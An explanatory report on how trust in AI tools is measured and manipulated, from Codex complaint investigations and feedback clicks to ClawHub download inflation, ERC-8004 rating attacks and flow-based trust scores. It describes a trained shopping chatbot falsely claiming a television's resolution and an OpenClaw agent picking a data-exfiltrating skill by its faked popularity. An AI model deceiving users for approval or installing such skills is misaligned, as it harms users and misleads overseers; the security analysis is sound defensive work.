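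OpenAI's Codex team used this kind of comparison in October 2025, when complaints about its programming tool were increasing but its main usage figures looked normal. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. The team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. It also moved OpenAI's staff to the same setup as customers, tested each type of hardware and different versions of the tool, and checked whether users on particular hardware were less likely to return.

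The team found no single large cause. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. A bug that made answers switch language had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Performance also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools. People can therefore get worse results from the same model because they are using it differently, and a developer who tests only the model may wrongly conclude that users are imagining the decline.

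Sorting complaints by server does not help if a change affects all or most users, as the lower reasoning setting did in Claude Code. In that case, a developer could keep a few per cent of users, chosen at random, on the old version without telling them. If both groups complain equally often, publicity or a change in how people use the tool is a more likely cause of the complaints than the new version.

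*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that even comparisons between random groups of users can mislead, because people adjust their requests to the model. Suppose two versions are both right on 95 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones. If one version leads users to raise their share of easy tasks from 50 to 70 per cent, for example by suggesting simple follow-ups, its success rate rises from 77.5 to 84.5 per cent, although it is no better at any task. Giving both versions the same set of tasks would show that they perform equally well.

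### People who stay silent

Few users click feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 36,000 exchanges in a chat tool for software developers and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks on about 200 of them, or 0.6 per cent. In Meta's chatbot, about 0.1 per cent of messages got a Love reaction, often in conversations about companionship or personal writing. Like the Tesla owners who log their drives, people who click are self-selected, and their preferences may not matter to someone checking a contract.

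Most dissatisfied users show it in ways other than clicking the dislike button. In 40,000 sampled sessions, *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 dislikes, but 10,337 signs of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. These signs include people who never click a feedback button, but they are harder to interpret. Someone may rephrase a request because the first one was unclear, or repeat it to see another version. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that feedback in follow-up messages helps developers understand users but is a noisy signal for training.

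A low click rate also makes the signal easy to manipulate. At Meta's rate, a million messages produce about 1,000 Love reactions, so 100 coordinated ones would make up 9 per cent of the new total. Someone who wants to change the model has a stronger reason to click than honest users, who gain little beyond the hope of a better product later.

### Keeping some measures out of training

Once a developer trains a model on user approval, a rise in approval is weak evidence that users' trust is justified. A fall is still a useful warning, because training pushes approval up. OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the GPT-4o problem after release, though it does not say whether that feedback meant clicks or written complaints. Complaints were a better guide to Claude's server faults because training had not shaped those faults to please users.

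Held-out raters, whose judgements are never used in training, are a partial remedy. They would notice if a chatbot kept saying goodbye because it had learned a habit of the people who click. They may not notice flattery, since they may enjoy it as much as other users do. The people in Naveed and Fain's experiment had no part in training the model, yet they rated the more accurate version lower. In the example with two styles, new users who didn't check the facts would also approve of 85 per cent of the agreeable answers. Held-out raters therefore need the time and knowledge to check answers. OpenAI promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try updates early, but people who volunteer for early versions are not a random sample.

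Developers can also ask for ratings after users know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot and simulated customers. A customer's result counted as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that didn't meet their needs, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. Training the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation raised satisfaction, but the average result fell below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. In one case the chatbot claimed that televisions had a resolution they lacked. Training it on ratings given after customers had learned more about their purchases improved both satisfaction and results. This method also did better in a study with human participants.

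Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and many users won't come back to report them. Liang and colleagues avoid the delay by simulating outcomes, but their method is only as good as the simulation. Even real outcomes don't reveal every mistake. A person who follows bad medical advice and recovers anyway may still approve of it a month later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same limit, because users can stay satisfied with a wrong answer for a long time.

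The most direct remedy is to use separate signals for training and monitoring. A developer might train on clicks but judge each version by having experts check a random sample of its answers. Checking 400 answers from each of two versions would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 88 to 80 per cent. It would not reveal a fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests. Complaints sorted by server are much better for detecting a fault that rare.

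A monitoring signal can also lose its value if the developer uses it to choose which version to release, because the highest of several scores probably overstates that version's quality, as on Chatbot Arena. Different experts should therefore check a new sample of answers from the chosen version. The developer will need another new sample if it rejects that version and tries again.

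## Open registries of AI agents and add-ons: ClawHub and ERC-8004

OpenAI and Anthropic could check users' complaints against their own records before acting on them. But people who choose an AI tool from an open registry, where anyone can publish, often have only download counts and other people's ratings to go by. ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to an AI assistant, ranks them partly by download count. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, lets almost anyone record a rating. Researchers have found that faking either signal can cost almost nothing.

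### Download counts on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, and it was briefly called Moltbot before becoming OpenClaw. It can manage email and calendars, and users extend it with add-ons called skills, which contain instructions for the AI model and sometimes code.

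In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do". He told The Stack that the marketplace did not check for repeat downloads by the same person, so he could push the skill's count above 4,000. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used it saw a message saying they had been hacked, "harmlessly".

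A download count is a weak trust signal even when nobody fakes it. People download a skill before they have tried it, so the count reflects what they expected, not how well the skill worked. They also see how many others have downloaded it, which can start an information cascade. Suppose 4,000 fake downloads attract 500 real ones. If the marketplace later deletes the fakes, the skill still keeps the 500 downloads they attracted.

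Users also have few other ways to judge a skill. O'Reilly points out that a cautious person could read a traditional program's code before running it, but a skill may consist largely of plain-language instructions, and nobody can tell exactly what the AI model will do just by reading them. OpenClaw asks for permission before it acts, but he expects people to click "Allow" out of habit after the first few requests.

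### A second fake favourite

By March ClawHub had limited how often one user or internet address could make requests, and it counted at most one download of a skill per hour from each. *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers at the security company Silverfort got around these checks. They published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars that also sent them the user's name and network domain. After they faked more than 20,000 downloads, the skill ranked first in its category.

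The skill then ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. The number of users may be much smaller, since 130 users whose assistants each ran the skill five times a day would produce the same total. Silverfort sells security products and uses the episode to promote one, but even 130 computers running a stranger's code would be a serious breach. The researchers reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

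The fix makes download counts harder to inflate but doesn't prevent it. A single address can add one download per hour, or 168 a week, so someone with 120 addresses could still add about 20,000 a week. Counting the people who still use a skill after a month would be more informative than counting downloads, but an attacker with many accounts could fake that too.

AI agents can fall for the same trick as people. When Silverfort asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendars, the agent picked the test skill and cited its high score, which depended partly on downloads. This was a single demonstration, but agents that use the same model and see the same scores will probably make similar choices. Their downloads would then raise the count further without adding independent judgements.

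Silverfort's remedy is a plug-in called ClawNet, which has the agent's AI model examine a skill before installation and can block it. An advantage is that it checks the skill's contents instead of its popularity. The company gives no figures for how many harmful skills the plug-in catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. Silverfort's own test skill had escaped detection because the code that sent out users' details looked like ordinary usage reporting.

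### Three registries and no official score

ClawHub's developers can correct a count or remove a skill, but no single company can delete an ERC-8004 rating, because the ratings are stored on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in its first draft, *ERC-8004*, as a way for agents from different organisations to find and hire one another without already trusting each other. The registries went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later.

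The standard defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. A rating is a number with optional labels for what it measures.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work and has put down a deposit as security.

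Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposes matching the kind of check to the stakes of the task, which can range from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. Ratings may be enough for ordering a pizza. But nobody had used the validation registry on these three blockchains by mid-May 2026, so ratings were the only kind of check available there, even for high-stakes tasks such as medical diagnosis.

The designers deliberately left out an official trust score. Anyone can get an average rating from the reputation registry, but they must specify which reviewers to include, and they can restrict the average to one label. The designers left more complicated calculations to outside services. This lets a hospital and a currency trader weigh the same ratings differently, but the registry doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding whose ratings to believe.

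Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
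| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

They set four conditions for treating an average rating as a trust signal. The ratings must be comparable, a few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it gains. They conclude that the reputation registry meets none of these conditions.

### Ratings on different scales

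Reviewers can attach any label to a rating and use any scale. Some reviewers on Base recorded agents' revenue, usually in the hundreds or thousands, while others used 1 for yes and 0 for no. An agent with a review of 4 out of 5, a 1 for being reachable and revenue of $1,600 would have a meaningless average rating of 535.

Such obvious cases are rare. Xiong and colleagues found 764 ratings above 100 and 20 below zero on Base, together about 0.6 per cent of the total. Incomparable ratings that look normal are harder to spot. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" included scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. Even someone who compared only ratings with that label would rank an agent with 5 out of 5 far below one with 60 out of 100.

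Agents rated on more than one blockchain offer a rough test of whether the ratings measure anything about the agent itself. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, or practically zero. Nearly all of them scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, some of these agents averaged as little as 40 on Base, so a user's impression of an agent could depend on which blockchain they checked.

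### How many ratings it takes to change a score

The deployed registry accepts ratings from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, so a single rating can move an average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. An additional rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. An earlier draft of the standard limited scores to the range 0 to 100, which would have prevented this.

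Even with such a limit, a few ratings can be enough. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone adds k ratings of the maximum value V. The new average is (nm + kV)/(n + k). To reach a target T, the attacker needs

k = n(T − m)/(V − T), rounded up

An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 needs 20 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs only one. Most agents are closer to the second case, since the average number of ratings per rated agent was 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues applied this calculation to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

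Lowering a high average is much easier than raising it, because a single rating can be further below the average than above it. An agent with 100 ratings and an average of 85 would need 50 more ratings, all of them 100, to reach 90. A competitor could pull an agent with 100 ratings and an average of 95 below 90 with six ratings of 0.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median, or with a mean that ignores the highest and lowest ratings. A median depends on the order of the ratings and not on how extreme they are, so an attacker needs roughly as many ratings as the honest reviewers to control it completely. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker wants to do. Suppose an agent has 20 honest ratings, all the same:

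| Honest ratings | Attacker's aim | Permitted values | False ratings needed with a mean | With a median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 80 | Raise the score to 90 | Any | 1 | 20 |
| 20 at 80 | Raise the score to 90 | 0 to 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 at 60 | Raise the score to 90 | 0 to 100 | 60 | 21 |
| 20 at 95 | Lower the score below 90 | 0 to 100 | 2 | 20 |

The median is far better at protecting a good agent from sabotage. But once ratings have a fixed range, the mean can be better at preventing false ratings from giving a poor agent a high score. With 21 false ratings, the agent rated 60 would have a median of 100, but a mean of just over 80. A registry could require a high score on both measures, so that anyone promoting a poor agent would have to meet the harder one.

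Neither measure helps when honest reviewers are in the minority or almost nobody has rated the agent. Limiting how much each account can contribute would prevent cases like the one on Base, where one account rated the same agent 1,181 times, but it would not stop one person from using many accounts.

### Evidence that the reviewer used the agent

A reviewer can attach a file with proof of payment or a reference to a particular task, but the registry doesn't require or check the file. Xiong and colleagues found neither kind of evidence for 98.7 per cent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain.

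They also checked Base for payments that reviewers had made but not mentioned, by searching for transfers of the digital dollar USDC of the kind used by x402, a payment system for software. About 94 per cent of reviewers had never made such a transfer, and these reviewers had written about 95 per cent of the ratings. This doesn't prove that the ratings were invented, since a reviewer could have used a free service or paid in another way. But about 41 per cent of the rated agents on Base had no link to a file describing what they did, which makes it hard to see how strangers would have found and used them.

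Requiring proof of payment would make false ratings more expensive, though perhaps not by much. Someone who owns both the reviewing account and the agent can pay themselves and lose only the transaction costs. If a payment service charges 10 per cent, a false rating backed by a $1 payment costs 10 cents. The requirement would also exclude ratings from honest users of free agents. Matos, in *Ethereum aims to stop rogue AI agents from stealing trust*, writes that big spenders would look trustworthy if people treated proof of payment as proof of credibility.

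### The price of a false rating

Submitting a rating costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Since the median agent needed one extra top rating to reach a score of 90, these are also the median costs of manipulating a score. At the median fee, matching the total number of ratings on Base would have cost about $330.

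An attacker's potential gain is harder to estimate. Xiong and colleagues used the payments that agents on Base had received as a measure of what was at stake. Among agents with traceable payments, the median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false rating, and the mean was $16.74. These figures leave out many payments, because several agents may share an account or receive money through an intermediary.

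The gain from a false rating is only the extra income it brings in, not the agent's total income. If a better score brought in 10 per cent more, the median agent would gain 7 cents, which is still about 26 times the cost. But the researchers did not measure whether customers took any notice of the scores, and manipulating them earns nothing if nobody reads them. There is therefore much better evidence that manipulation is cheap than that it is profitable.

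### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain account needs money for fees, and the record shows which account first supplied it. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' accounts back to their first funders and flagged those with a common source as coordinated. They then recalculated agents' scores without the flagged ratings:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
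| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that had others too | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

If the flags are right, coordinated reviewers supplied over 90 per cent of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and Base, so replacing the mean with a median would achieve little there. Without those reviewers, most rated agents on the two chains would have no crowd left to judge them.

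But sharing a funder is weak evidence of coordination. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, which may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from the same account. The researchers excluded automated contracts as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges' ordinary accounts. A platform that gives new users a little money to cover fees could also make its honest customers look like one group. Platforms already register agents for users, and an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 identities to separate accounts.

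The error could be large. Suppose 100 unrelated reviewers each got their first money from one of 50 exchange accounts, chosen at random. If two reviewers with the same funder count as a group, the method would wrongly flag about 86 per cent of the reviewers.

The few ratings with proof of payment also raise doubts. Of 770 such ratings on Base, the method flagged 713, or 92.6 per cent, the same proportion as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues explain that reviewers can enter anything they like as proof. Yet they also traced 669 of the 770 to real payments, so at least 612 were both flagged and linked to a real payment. Either the method flagged many paying customers, or people were paying themselves to support false ratings. The researchers could not tell which, because nearly all the money had gone through one shared account that holds payments until a job is done.

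Some groups look automated. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those accounts never made another transaction. This is much stronger evidence than a shared funder alone. However, the flagging method could miss this group, one of the clearest cases, because the money passed through a contract and the method excludes contracts as funders. A careful attacker could also avoid the flag by funding each account from a different source.

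Automated ratings can be honest. On BNB Smart Chain, a group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about 74 per cent of the blockchain's total, and gave a score of 70 in nearly three quarters of them. Someone promoting an agent would probably give it a higher score. The accounts might belong to a service that tests agents automatically and publishes the results. If so, its ratings could be useful, but they should count as the opinion of one rater instead of 20.

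Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each funder. This is less drastic than deleting flagged ratings, but it would still give thousands of honest customers of one exchange the combined influence of a single person. Anyone using such a limit should first remove known exchange accounts and see how many flags remain. Checking a random sample of flagged groups for repeated scores, identical labels and synchronised activity would give a better idea of how often the method is wrong.

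### Many agents with few owners or reviewers

The number of registered agents is also a poor guide to how many people are involved. On Ethereum, one transaction registered 182 agents, and the top 1 per cent of accounts owned 58.5 per cent of all agents. OB-David analysed data up to 9 June 2026 in the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* and found that about 40 per cent of agents belonged to at most 45 accounts, each with more than 250 agents. Counting accounts is not reliable either, because some of these large accounts may be platforms holding agents for many customers, and one person can have many accounts.

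In the same data, only 179 of about 34,000 agents had more than one reviewer. Of the agents that had any reviewers, 89 per cent had just one. For those agents, the crowd's rating is a single account's opinion, and the mean and median of reviewers' scores are identical. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study that similarly found many registrations but little activity, with most of the useful evidence concentrated in a small group of agents.

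Ratings of agents by other agents were still rare in OB-David's data. If they become common, counting one vote per agent would give the most influence to whoever registers the most agents. It would be sensible to limit votes by the person or company behind the agents instead, but the registries have no reliable way to identify them.

An agent's owner can also sell its identity, ratings included, or replace the AI model behind it. The ratings would then describe an agent that no longer exists. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes linking each identity to its operator, software version and permitted tasks, among other things. Readers could then ignore ratings of earlier versions, but each version would have even fewer reviewers.

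### Leaving the filtering to readers

The designers of *ERC-8004* did not intend the raw average as a trust score. In a discussion of the standard that predates the study, one of them argued that nobody would rely on a single rating, because people would "always aggregate entries" and filter or weight them by the reviewer's reputation. The specification also warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks.

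This is a fair defence of the registry as a public record, but a weaker one of it as a source of trust, because readers still need to know which reviewers to believe. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers had not yet emerged, although one company, Helixa, already calculates its own scores for agents on Base. A hospital that already knows 20 reliable reviewers could filter by them, but it could also ask them directly. The registry would be most useful to newcomers who don't know any reviewers, but they are the least able to choose a filter.

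Matos warns that if a few services filter for everyone, they could become the gatekeepers that the open registry was meant to avoid. That might still be better than a closed marketplace, since competing services could use the same public ratings and outsiders could check their calculations. As an alternative, *AgentValve* (2026) measures trust through a network of relationships, which limits how much trust an attacker can gain by inventing identities.

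An earlier draft of the standard required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. Ethereum acknowledged that this would only partly reduce spam, since an attacker's agent could authorise the attacker's other accounts. The requirement could also have let agents block reviews from dissatisfied customers. The deployed version dropped it, so anyone can now rate an agent without its permission, including honest critics and spammers.

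Later in the *ERC-8004* discussion, one participant suggested that each agent's owner should put down a deposit that grows with the value of the work, and lose part of it if independent judges upheld a complaint. Anyone registering ten thousand fake agents would then have to put down ten thousand deposits. Xiong and colleagues suggest deposits for reviewers as well, who would lose them if someone successfully disputed their ratings.

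Deposits work best for expensive tasks. Few people would put down $5 to review a service that cost them 70 cents, and investigating a dispute could easily cost more than the service did. Dishonest reviewers may be more willing to pay, because they expect a return. Someone also has to judge the disputes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that in open environments with no central authority, the organisation that deploys an agent cannot put many of the necessary controls in place. ClawHub's developers could fix their download counter in a day, but changing how everyone reads ERC-8004 ratings would require many separate services to agree.

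## Trust scores computed from payments

An average of ERC-8004 ratings counts every account equally, so anyone who opens more accounts gains more influence. An alternative is to weight each rating by who trusts the rater. A thousand new accounts would then add nothing unless someone with influence already trusted them. Such a scheme can use payments instead of ratings, since buying from a provider is also a sign of trust.

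### Weighting raters by who trusts them

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed an early version for file-sharing networks, where some members answered almost any request with a fake file. Each member would get a score based on other members' experiences with that member, weighted by those other members' own scores.

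Each member counts the satisfactory downloads from every other member and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It then sets negative totals to zero and divides the rest by their sum to get shares of trust. If B's totals are 6 for A, 2 for C and −3 for D, B gives three quarters of its trust to A, a quarter to C and none to D. Because each member's shares add up to 1, nobody gains influence by handing out very high scores.

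The algorithm then repeatedly recalculates everyone's score:

new score of j = (1 − a) × sum over all i of (score of i × share of i's trust that goes to j) + a × p(j)

The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for "pre-trusted" members, such as the network's designers. If only one member is pre-trusted, p is 1 for that member and 0 for everyone else. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing, and each round extends the inquiry by one step, from a member's acquaintances to their acquaintances and so on.

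Suppose A is the only pre-trusted member, a is 0.2, and everyone starts with the same score. A gives all its trust to B, and B divides its trust as above. C and D collude by giving all their trust to each other. In the first round, A gets 0.8 × 0.75 × 25 + 20 = 35 per cent.

| Round | A | B | C | D | C and D together | C and D together if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
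| 1 | 35.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 25.6% | 21.6% | 16.0% | 37.6% | 67.2% |
| Long run | 38.5% | 30.8% | 17.1% | 13.7% | 30.8% | 100% |

Without a pre-trusted member, trust keeps flowing from B to C but never back, so the colluders end up with all of it. Adding a pre-trusted member cuts their share to less than a third. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the algorithm greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 per cent of members were colluding.

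Even so, a fake partner raises C's score. Without one, C's unassigned trust would go to A, as the algorithm prescribes, and C's long-run score would be only about 8 per cent. A hundred partners would raise it no more than one does, because they would only recirculate the trust that B gave C. If *a* were 0.1 instead of 0.2, a single partner would lift C to 27 per cent, above A's 25 per cent. Raising *a* weakens colluders but gives the pre-trusted members more power over everyone's score.

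EigenTrust also assumes that members who supply good files report honestly on others, which a patient attacker can exploit. Its scores, like Chatbot Arena's, are only relative, so two members with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts EigenTrust to networks of AI agents. Each agent has a separate reputation for each topic, because it could otherwise earn trust on one kind of task and abuse it on another. The evidence so far comes from simulations.

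### Copying the whole network

A useful rule has to give some members a special position to be secure, even though this may seem unfair. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful rule can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all identities symmetrically. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves their scores unchanged. Such a rule can take into account who trusts whom, but not who anyone is. The result is limited to useful rules because a rule that gives everyone the same score is symmetric and impossible to manipulate.

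To see why, imagine a network of 1,000 members in which the lowest-ranked member wants to be first. She opens 1,000 fake accounts and has them trust one another in exactly the same pattern as the real ones. A symmetric rule can't distinguish the two networks, so it must give the copy of the top member the same score as the original. She owns that copy, so she reaches joint first place without earning anyone's trust.

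The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric ranking is safe even if an attacker can add only one identity. EigenTrust with pre-trusted members isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the example with C and D shows that an asymmetric ranking isn't necessarily safe.

### Trust as a limited flow

Another way to break the symmetry is to calculate trust from one user's position. The user sets a limit for each person they trust, and those people set limits for others. A provider's score is the largest amount that can flow from the user to the provider without exceeding any limit.

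Suppose a user trusts two colleagues, P up to 10 units and Q up to 8. P trusts an honest provider, H, up to 6, and Q trusts H up to 5. Both amounts are within the user's limits for P and Q, so H scores 11. P also trusts an attacker, X, up to 3. X opens 100 accounts, trusts each up to 1,000, and has them all trust a worthless product, Z, up to 1,000. A count of endorsements would put Z ahead of H by 100 to 2. But the user's trust can reach the fake accounts only through P's link to X, which has a limit of 3, so Z scores 3.

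The maximum flow from the user to the provider equals the smallest total capacity of any "cut", a set of links whose removal would separate the two. Here, P's link to X is a cut with capacity 3. X can raise Z's score only by persuading P, Q or the user to extend more trust, and creating more accounts doesn't help X do that.

Loiseau points out that this protects a provider's score but not its rank. Suppose X also trusts another product, W, up to 3, and Q trusts W up to 1, so W scores 4 and ranks above Z. X can move its endorsement of W to a separate account that nobody trusts. Z still scores 3, but W falls to 1. PathRank, which uses the shortest path of trust to each member, protects both. However, it ignores the extra evidence when several trusted people independently support the same provider.

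Post, Shah and Mislove applied maximum flow to online marketplaces in 2011. Their system, Bazaar, builds a network from past successful transactions and treats a purchase as safe if the maximum flow between buyer and seller exceeds the price. The result is a yes-or-no judgement about one purchase, but someone choosing an AI agent usually wants to rank several agents.

### Ranking AI services by what similar buyers paid

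In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested such rankings on payments made through x402, the payment system for software. All four researchers worked at Circle Research at the time. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so it has an interest in showing that payment records are useful. The data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March to August 2026, with a median payment of one cent.

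Anduin starts with the providers a buyer has already paid. It finds other buyers who paid the same providers, then looks at where else those buyers spent money. Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. Two other buyers also use it, and both have paid a new summarising service. The first paid each service $8 and the second paid each $1. The researchers propose three ways to score the summarising service:

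- Maximum flow gives it 4, because the buyer's own $4 limits the total.
- Summed flow limits each of the other buyers separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, so the score is 5.
- Amplified flow multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of other buyers who link the two services, here two, and lets them share the resulting limit of $8. The score is 8.

As with ERC-8004, an attacker can have fake buyers pay its own service and lose little more than the transaction fees. But here, those buyers count only if they also pay a real provider that the target buyer uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, a fake service's score can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid to such providers, however many accounts the attacker opens.

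To measure accuracy, they calculated scores from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers could be used for this test, because the rest either stopped paying or didn't try an established provider that was new to them. The buyers had an average of 381 candidates to choose from. The researchers then calculated the lowest cost of pushing a fake service up the rankings of all 813 buyers:

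| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Collaborative filtering, a standard method for recommending products, counts how many buyers who share a provider with a given buyer have paid the candidate. It was about as accurate as amplified flow, with a difference of about three buyers. But taking first place cost 23 times as much under amplified flow, where it required 20 per cent of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent. Taking a place in the top 25 cost about 11 times as much under amplified flow.

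Maximum flow is secure but often can't separate good candidates, because all those that reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending tie. This happened for 78 per cent of buyers. Ranking by total number of buyers separates candidates better but is easier to manipulate. Overtaking the most popular provider would take 12.8 million fake payments, but most providers have so few customers that reaching the top 25 would take far fewer.

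One favourable assumption behind the cost figures is that the attacker does not control any provider the buyer already uses. If such a provider secretly refunded the fake buyers' payments, the attack would cost little more than fees. The figures also include everything the attacker pays to real providers as a loss, although the attacker gets a service in return. The attack would cost much less for someone who needed those services anyway or could resell them.

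The 813 buyers also differed widely from the average. The biggest had spent $12,612, and taking first place in that buyer's ranking cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of that spending. If the fake service then attracted 5 per cent of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days, it would earn about $630. The 734 smallest buyers had spent only about $5 each, and payments that small can't do much to deter someone who hopes to steal a password worth thousands of dollars.

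### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Purdue University, Google and Mysten Labs, uses trust links to set a spending limit rather than to produce a perfect score. A payment goes ahead only if the links between buyer and provider have enough unused capacity, which limits how much money a mistaken judgement can cost.

Suppose buyer E trusts B up to $10 and B trusts provider C up to $8. E pays C $5, which reserves $5 on both links. Until E reports on the result, only $3 more can reach C by this route, even if someone else also sends payments through B. E's report then changes the limits:

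| E's report | E's link to B | B's link to C | New direct link from E to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | $10 | $8 | $5 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | $10 | $8 | None |
| Negative | $5 | $3 | None |

At any moment, the honest agents together can't lose more than the total capacity of their links to dishonest ones. In the tests, adding up to 10,000 fake identities didn't change this limit, while two simpler policies, which set spending limits from total positive feedback, allowed 10,000 times as much loss. Those policies' limits were designed to grow with the number of identities, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about real markets. The proof that fake accounts can't create links from honest agents is stronger evidence.

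The limit applies to money at risk at one time, not to losses over a year. If E doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the $5 becomes available again, and C can cheat E repeatedly. The possible loss grows if E is pleased with a convincing but wrong answer, because positive feedback raises the limit. After ten such $5 purchases, E would trust C directly up to $50. A provider could also do good work until its limits were high and then start cheating.

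Dishonest buyers can also destroy the capacity of links between honest agents by buying from honest providers and leaving negative reports. AgentValve limits this loss to the amount the attackers have paid honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a route. With routes of up to ten links, $1 of payments could destroy at most $9 of capacity. But a refund would return the attacker's money without removing the trust it had bought, so the attack could cost less than the original payments.

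Shorter routes would reduce that risk but block more honest payments. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 possible payments. With a single path of at most two links, 13 per cent of the payments could go ahead. With up to eight paths of at most ten links each, 50 per cent could. Another 44 per cent would have failed under any route limits because the links had too little capacity. In a simulated network of 8,192 accounts, each with six high-capacity links, every payment succeeded at the same settings. AgentValve could therefore work well in a busy market, but it would block about half of these payments in a market as sparse as today's.

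It is also expensive for small purchases. Approving a payment over a direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median payment in the Anduin data was one cent. A cheaper blockchain would help, but for one-cent purchases a buyer might do better to skip the check and accept an occasional loss.

### Newcomers

A buyer who has never paid anyone has no links, so Anduin can't score any provider for them. A new provider has no score until someone linked to the buyer tries it. Even established buyers need some history. With 15 days of payments, Anduin could reach the provider a buyer would choose next in 70.5 per cent of cases, compared with 90.7 per cent with 90 days.

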